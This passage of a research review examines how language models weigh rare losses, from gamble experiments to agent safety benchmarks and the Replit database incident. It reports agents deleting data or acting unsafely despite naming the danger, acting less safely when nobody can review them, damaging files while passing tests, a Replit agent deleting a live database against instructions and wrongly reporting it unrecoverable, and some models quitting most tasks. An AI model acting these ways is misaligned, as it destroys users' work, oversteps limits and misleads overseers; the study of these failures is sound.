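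| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

With lists of past outcomes, the three reasoning models had a γ of almost exactly 1 in the main fit, and the formula predicted their choices very well. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed about as close to expected value as with stated odds, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from it somewhat.

The conversational models moved much further from expected value when they read lists of past outcomes, while people moved closer to it. People's γ rose from 0.79 to 0.92, which fits the usual finding that rare outcomes have less influence on people who learn from experience.

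Three of the four conversational models had a γ below 1 with lists, and Claude Haiku's was just under 1. Taken literally, these values mean the models mostly *over*weighted small probabilities. But the formula predicted their choices poorly, and the alternative fit reverses the conclusion for two of them. DeepSeek-Chat treats a 10% chance as about 16% according to the main fit and as about 0.3% according to the alternative, which matched its choices somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.59. Ge and colleagues prefer the main fit because the alternative can't separate loss aversion from consistency, which have the same effect when every outcome is a loss. They also warn against treating any of the fitted numbers as precise.

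The main fit is also weak evidence about how DeepSeek-Chat handles losses. Its consistency parameter for losses was 0.01, the lowest value allowed, so the fit predicts nearly random choices between losses. The fitted γ of 0.72 therefore comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-Chat's choices between gains.

Other researchers have also found that these formulas fit some language models poorly. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B. Li and colleagues' finding that models treat unlikely events as even less likely than stated also depends on a fitted formula. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that lists make conversational models' choices worse, but it doesn't establish whether these models overweight or underweight rare events.

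### Longer lists and mathematical training

The commercial conversational models chose better with 100 outcomes than with 20, and best when the odds were stated. Reasoning models changed less. The models do not seem to have been exceeding the amount of text they can read, since longer lists should then have made their choices worse. DeepSeek-Chat can read about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and a list of 100 numbers uses a tiny part of that.

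A model can average the outcomes in a list correctly and still choose the worse option, because the list itself can be misleading. The options in the first pair are so close in value that the worse one has the higher average almost half the time when each list contains 100 outcomes. The reasoning models' near-perfect fits therefore make sense only if the researchers judged their choices by the frequencies in the lists.

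Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B are open models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Each comes in a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or reasoning. In all three cases, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was closer to expected value. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

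With lists, the advantage was less reliable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was almost perfectly predictable with stated odds, but the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.54 with lists, not much above the conversational version's 0.46. Nearly all the open models, including the reasoning models, moved far from expected value when they read lists. Models with 30 or 32 billion parameters shifted more than those with 7 billion, but their choices still differed less from expected value.

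Olmo's developers also released copies from three stages of training: imitation of worked examples, learning from comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. When the odds were stated, the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B already followed a consistent rule after the first stage. The conversational version started from that copy and became less consistent with further training. This suggests that the examples a model imitates matter a great deal. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the two later stages.

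Their own results for lists hint at an exception. The correlation for the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B was 0.61 after the first training stage, 0.96 after the next and 1.00 at the end. The 32-billion-parameter version started at 0.95 and showed no such improvement. A small model may need more training to estimate odds from a list of outcomes than to compare stated odds, but the evidence for this comes from only one model.

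Asking for mathematics in the prompt worked less well than training. Most conversational models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, and the experiment didn't control which came first, so some models may have written their choice before the explanation could inform it.

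### Could these gambles reveal underweighting?

In the third pair, a 10% chance of losing 7 is an average loss of 0.7, and a 20% chance of losing 4 is an average loss of 0.8, so the option with the rarer, larger loss is better. A model that ignored the 10% chance would choose that option and look rational. In the gains version, the same model would choose the 20% chance of winning 4 over the 10% chance of winning 7, which is also correct.

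The second pair has the same weakness. Its rare outcome is the 20% chance that nothing happens. A model that ignored this chance would take the gamble when 5,000 was a gain and avoid it when 5,000 was a loss, which are also the choices with the higher expected value. These gambles can show that a model overweights rare outcomes, but not that it neglects them.

The first pair has no rare outcomes, and it doesn't rule out underweighting. A chooser with γ = 2, who treats a 10% chance as about 1%, would make all six choices correctly if σ were also 2. This explains why, for stated odds, the main fit gave GPT-5.1 a γ of 0.81 even though the range of plausible values calculated for it was 1.14 to 1.22. Both 0.81 and 1.16 reproduce the expected-value choices when paired with the right σ, so a fit to six choices can't distinguish them.

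The lists are more informative because their frequencies vary by chance. Suppose that the loss of 7 appears three times in 20 outcomes and the loss of 4 appears four times. The losses total 21 and 16, so the option with the rarer loss is now worse, and a model that neglected that loss would choose wrongly. The reasoning models' γ of about 1 with lists is therefore better evidence of correct weighting than their choices from stated odds.

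That evidence covers only outcomes that appeared in the lists, at probabilities around 10% or more, and the loss at 10% was just 7 points. About 12% of 20-outcome lists would not contain the 10% loss. If a loss had a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 90% of 100-outcome lists would not contain it, and even a perfectly calculated average of those lists would leave it out. A list of 100 outcomes without a loss rules out, with 95% confidence, only loss probabilities above about 3%, so a careful reader would allow for the possibility of a loss that hasn't happened yet. The experiment didn't test whether models allow for such losses.

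Horowitz and Plonsky used a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 10 points, which two older models mostly took. This gamble would be a better test for reasoning models because neglecting the rare loss leads to the wrong choice, and a list of 100 outcomes would almost certainly contain that loss.

### Rarer and larger losses with stated odds

When a model is told the odds of a disaster, it isn't missing evidence about them, so any remaining neglect must come from how it uses those odds. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 to choose between losing $5 for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. They also asked them to choose between gaining $5 for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining $5,000. In each choice, the two options are equal on average. Most people take the gamble for the gain and pay the $5 to avoid the large loss.

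Bini and colleagues sorted each pair of answers into "rational", "human-like" or "other", but did not break down the last category. In a similar question with even odds and a sure loss of $500, they counted a pair as rational only if the model took the sure amount both times. The table assumes they used the same definition here. If so, the model risked the $5,000 loss in every "other" pair, because it avoids that risk in both the rational and human-like pairs.

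| Model | Risked a 50% chance of losing $1,000 | Risked a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 72% |

Claude and Gemini gambled in both cases, so they may have preferred any gamble to a sure loss. Llama refused the gamble at even odds but usually accepted it when the loss was larger and much rarer, as it would if it underweighted the rare loss. GPT-4 did the reverse. With one question and options that had equal averages, none of these choices was clearly a mistake.

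Bini and colleagues instructed the models to act as a rational investor. When they added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the human mistakes it described, the share of rational answers to the prospect-theory questions fell by about 29 percentage points.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that successive OpenAI models moved closer to expected value on simple gambles and were less affected by details such as the order of the options and the format of the answer. Older models came closest to expected value when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers suspect that models increasingly just calculate the answer.

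Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, with equal odds. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at about 5% less than its average when that average was $10, and about 15% less when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 10% to 24%. This is encouraging, but the worst result in the largest gamble was still a gain of $5 million. Mikaelson and colleagues list very unlikely, extreme outcomes as a gap that matters for safety.

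A reasoning model that weighs bare numbers correctly may choose differently when the same numbers appear in a story. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models stories in which three options had the same expected value. In a championship game, the models chose the safest tactic 89% of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shifted almost as much as the others. The effect disappeared when Payne gave o3 and GPT-4o similar choices in mathematical notation. The shift is not clearly a bias, though, because a team that far behind with two minutes left may need a long shot.

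*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that can distinguish misjudging a probability from misusing it. A model reads a case, such as a student's record, and estimates the chance that the student will drop out. In a fresh conversation, it reads the same case along with how bad each mistake would be, estimates the chance again and decides whether to intervene. If the estimate changes, the stakes have distorted the model's belief. If the decision doesn't follow from the new estimate, the model has weighed the mistakes incorrectly. Six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, made both kinds of error. Training on worked decisions reduced these errors substantially, including on kinds of cases absent from the training data.

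The worst mistake in these cases, failing to intervene when needed, was ten times as bad as intervening unnecessarily, so a model should intervene whenever it puts the chance of disaster above 1/11. This is the same threshold as in the gamble between +1 and −10. If failing to intervene were 10,000 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1 in 10,000, and a model would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. A model that rounded both to zero would not intervene in either case, so it would fail to prevent the disaster.

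## Language-model agents with tools and irreversible damage

An agent with tools can delete files, send messages and move money, so its mistakes can cause irreversible damage. Language models can usually identify which of these actions are dangerous, but in tests they often take them anyway. This shows that agents neglect serious harm, but not whether they neglect it more when it is rare, because few of the tests specify how likely the harm is, and many use situations in which other agents have already behaved badly.

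### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what nine models knew about a risk with how those models acted. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the software tools, so an agent can "delete" files without harming real ones. They started with 934 runs by several agents on 144 tasks, kept those that a language-model judge rated as risky, and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, which left 328 runs.

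Each run became three tests. In the knowledge test, the model read a short, general description, such as an agent freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. In the identification test, it answered the same question about the full record of the run. In the execution test, it received the record up to just before the risky action and had to continue the task. A judge rated the safety of its next steps from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

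All nine models scored above 98% on the knowledge test. They averaged 78% on the identification test and 13% on the execution test. The table gives seven of the models' scores on the last two tests, along with two attempts to make the agents safer.

| Model | Recognised the risk in the record | Avoided it | Avoided it with safety instructions | Avoided it with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
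| Claude 3 Opus | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The execution test was much stricter than the other two, which exaggerates the gap. It failed any continuation that the judge considered less than completely safe. Every run in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Because some agent had already done something risky in these runs, the 13% pass rate doesn't mean that agents act unsafely 87% of the time in ordinary work.

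The verifier results are better evidence that the models could recognise risks they failed to avoid when acting, because the verifier is the same model as the agent, in a separate role. It reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out and sends back criticism if it finds a risk. Another copy of the model first rewrites the detailed record as a general description, since models recognise risks best in that form. Across the eight models that Tang and colleagues tested this way, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% for safety instructions alone.

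People who overestimated the chance of a rare loss and still risked it showed a similar mismatch between judgement and choice, but their gamble had fixed odds. Tang and colleagues asked models only whether an action was risky. A model could reasonably answer yes whether it put the chance of harm at 1% or 90%, so we can't tell from its answer how much weight the harm should have had.

### Making the harm worse

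In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and changed one feature of the danger at a time. They started with 157 recorded runs in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, cut each off at a decision point, and rewrote many to produce 1,249 test items. For each item, 20 models wrote a thought and then an action, and a panel of three language models judged both.

Some of the rewrites changed the harm's intensity, or how bad the action's direct result would be. Others changed its scale, its reversibility, the vulnerability of whoever it affected, the number of other systems that depended on the target, or the chance for someone to review the action first. For example, a rewrite could make a deletion irreversible by replacing a command that keeps a recoverable copy with one that does not.

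In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. At that time a video editor is still running, and the computer warns that data may be lost. The agent notices the warning and shuts the computer down anyway. In the version with more severe harm, a database transfer is under way, with 47 of 312 tables complete, and the agent waits.

The agent was therefore more careful when the harm was worse, but the worse harm may also have been easier to recognise. The agent mentioned the less severe danger without treating it as a concern, but described the likely consequences of the more severe one. An agent can be more careful about worse harms without weighing the size of the loss against the value of finishing the task.

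The main results cover requests that would cause harm if carried out, so the agent should stop, ask or suggest something else. Averaged over some of the models, the rate of unsafe actions was 38% when the harm was more intense, 41% when the target was more vulnerable, 57% when the scale was larger and 60% when nobody could review the action. The last two rates were the highest, so the rate for irreversible harm was at most 57%.

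These averages don't show that agents care more about intensity than about scale, because the rewrites used different sets of scenarios. Comparing each scenario with its rewritten version is more informative. When Shang and colleagues removed oversight, 45 of 86 safe choices became unsafe (52%). When they increased the scale, 14 of 78 did (18%). Some choices might have changed by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

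A careful agent should take more care when nobody can catch its mistakes. But some of these rewrites also gave the agent permission. In one, the user called a customer list standard marketing information, approved sharing it, and then became unavailable. All nine models in that comparison shared the list, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns about privacy law before doing so. The models may have neglected the harm or thought that the decision belonged to the user.

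A similar comparison that varied only whether the damage could be repaired would be the most direct test of whether agents take more care when it can't. The danger would need to be equally obvious in both cases.

Shang and colleagues also wrote versions in which the agent could carry out the request safely. The five most capable models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of these items, compared with 27% to 40% of those with no safe way to comply. For the ten general-purpose open models, the rates were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%, respectively. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that the models looked for a safe method. In the safe version of the midnight shutdown, the user had saved all the work, so an agent that simply obeyed would have passed.

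### Naming a danger and ignoring it

The written thoughts help to show whether an agent failed to recognise danger or recognised it and acted unsafely anyway. In items with no safe method, between about a quarter and a half of unsafe actions for the five most capable models followed a thought that treated the danger as a concern. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 32% of those items, and had raised the danger in about half of these cases.

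Among the same five models, the rate of unsafe actions was still 33 to 67 percentage points lower when the thought treated the danger as a reason for concern than when it mentioned the danger only as a fact. Writing a thought at all may have helped a little, since the rate rose by 1 to 11 points when Shang and colleagues had four models act without writing one.

The division between these two kinds of failure is approximate. The panel rates recognition less reliably than safety. In a test with a larger panel, the judges agreed with people on 68% of recognition ratings and 79% of safety ratings. An agent's written thought may also omit something that affected its action.

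Tang and colleagues' models seem much better at recognising danger, but their task was easier because the record showed them the risky action and the question told them to look for risk. Shang and colleagues' models had to detect the danger unprompted while trying to finish a task. A model can identify a command as dangerous when asked, yet fail to take the danger into account when using it. A verifier helps because it checks for danger every time.

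### Tasks that succeed and still do damage

Agents can also cause damage while doing what the user asked. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 150 coding tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage being tested for.

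The 37% comes from tasks selected because a weaker agent did damage on them, so it is not an estimate for ordinary work. A language model reworded each original task up to five times, stopping once the weaker agent completed the task and also did damage. The rewordings left out a constraint or gave the agent more freedom, but never asked for the damage. Chen and colleagues then kept the 150 examples that language-model judges rated highest. In their results, wording that led a weaker agent to do damage often had the same effect on a stronger one.

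The original test for each task checked only whether the agent had done what the user wanted, so the script that emptied the first file passed. If training used the same test as its reward, the damage wouldn't lower the agent's reward, even if it happened in every run. The problem would then be a missing penalty, as in the driving rewards that favoured a crash, rather than too little weight on a rare loss. Chen and colleagues tested finished agents, so their experiment doesn't show whether training caused this behaviour.

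Agents may also carry on because nobody has told them they can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with vague requests in ToolEmu. One request was to give "Alice Smith" access for a delivery, without saying which Alice Smith. They rated the safety of 12 models from 0 to 3. Telling the models they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

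Permission to stop therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement. The stronger instruction gave the models no new facts about the task, so it must have changed how they looked for danger or how much weight they gave it. It also made some models quit very often. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, while its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit only 12%, and its score rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Several open models hardly changed.

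### Trading options

Financial markets make losses easy to measure. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price for a limited time. The buyer pays the seller a fee and can lose no more than that, but the seller can lose many times the fee if the price moves far enough. Selling options can therefore resemble the gamble with frequent small gains and a rare large loss.

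In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight models trade options in a simulation using 2025 market data. In a task about company earnings reports, the agents mainly bought options in 645 of 755 cases (85%) and mainly sold them in 76 (10%). An agent that ignored rare large losses might be expected to sell more, but this task favoured buying because the goal was to profit from large price movements.

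Because the agents bought so many options, they had few unusually large losses. Across this task and a one-day trading task, they had five such losses and 38 unusually large gains. They typically lost a small amount. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how agents respond to rare disasters.

The few sales show that a strategy can lose money even when most of its trades are profitable. In the one-day task, MiniMax-M3 made 39 trades that began with selling a call option (an option to buy). It made money on 59% of them but lost about $1,700 overall, because its average loss was about five times its average gain. It made about $600 from selling put options (options to sell).

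In another task, the agents had to protect a portfolio of shares. On average, they reduced the portfolio's largest fall in value by 4.2 percentage points. Simply buying protection on every scheduled trading day reduced it by 8.2 points and earned about the same return. The agents may have valued protection too little, but the comparison covers only five shares, all of which rose during the year. One model also failed to hold many of the shares it was supposed to protect. Luo and colleagues stress that their analysis of which risks the agents carried doesn't show whether the agents mispriced them.

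### The Replit database

Agents can destroy valuable data outside a simulation. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

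The agent's explanation afterwards was that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation without access to what caused its action. It is clearer that the agent could delete live data and that the only safeguard was a written instruction. Following an instruction too literally can't explain the deletion, because the agent broke an explicit instruction.

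We can't estimate how often such deletions happen from this one incident, because it could have come from a thousand similar sessions or a hundred million. People rarely publish reports of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so a larger collection of incidents would have the same problem unless it also included a count of the safe sessions.

Judging whether an agent takes too much risk requires knowing how often its actions cause damage. Suppose skipping a check saves one minute of work and a deletion destroys 1,000 hours of work. Skipping the check saves time on average only if it causes a deletion less than once in 60,000 times. A developer would need to observe about 180,000 skipped checks without a deletion to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate was that low.

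### Why agents take the destructive action

One possible explanation is that agents learned to skip checks from training episodes in which skipping them did no harm. Similarly, agents trained with normalised rewards learned to prefer the shortcut no matter how large its rare loss was. Tang, Shang, Chen and their colleagues all tested models that had already been trained, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation. An experimenter could test it by training copies of one model on the same tasks and varying how often skipping checks caused a disaster.

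Some evidence suggests that agents carry dangerous habits from one task to another. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that procedures agents had saved from earlier tasks led to harm in later, harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. But the earlier tasks included malicious requests, so this doesn't show that agents learn dangerous shortcuts from harmless work.

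The explanation that models fail to recognise the danger has more direct support. Shang and colleagues examined 447 unsafe actions from the items with larger scale or less oversight. In 77% of them, the model did not treat the danger as a concern in its reasoning. In another 22%, it named the danger and acted anyway. Better recognition might therefore prevent many of these actions, but not all.

Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment is the best test of whether agents follow instructions too literally, because it changed only what the agents knew about stopping. The improvement suggests that the usual instructions push agents towards finishing the task. Chen and colleagues showed that a vague request can leave room for damage, but they selected their requests for that effect, so their results can't show how often vagueness causes damage.

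Training on written accounts of disasters could instead lead models to overestimate danger, much as people give rare outcomes more weight after reading about them. People write about the time a command destroyed a company's data, but seldom about the thousands of times it worked. Overestimating danger could help explain why models so readily call an action risky, but the knowledge test can't confirm this because every correct answer was yes.

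This caution may not carry over to actions. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers do most safety training in conversations, and that this training may transfer poorly to tool use. If so, a model's answers might reflect the disasters it has read about, while its actions reflect what training rewarded. Comparing a model before and after it learned to use tools would show whether its answers stayed cautious while its actions became riskier.

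A test of underweighting would also need to vary the odds. An experimenter could tell an agent that a fast clean-up command permanently destroys customer records once in 100, 10,000 or 1 million runs, and that a slower command never does, then vary the number of records at risk to see when the agent switches to the slower command. If the agent kept using the fast command when the expected damage outweighed the time saved, it would be underweighting the loss, provided it understood the odds and its instructions let it choose either command.
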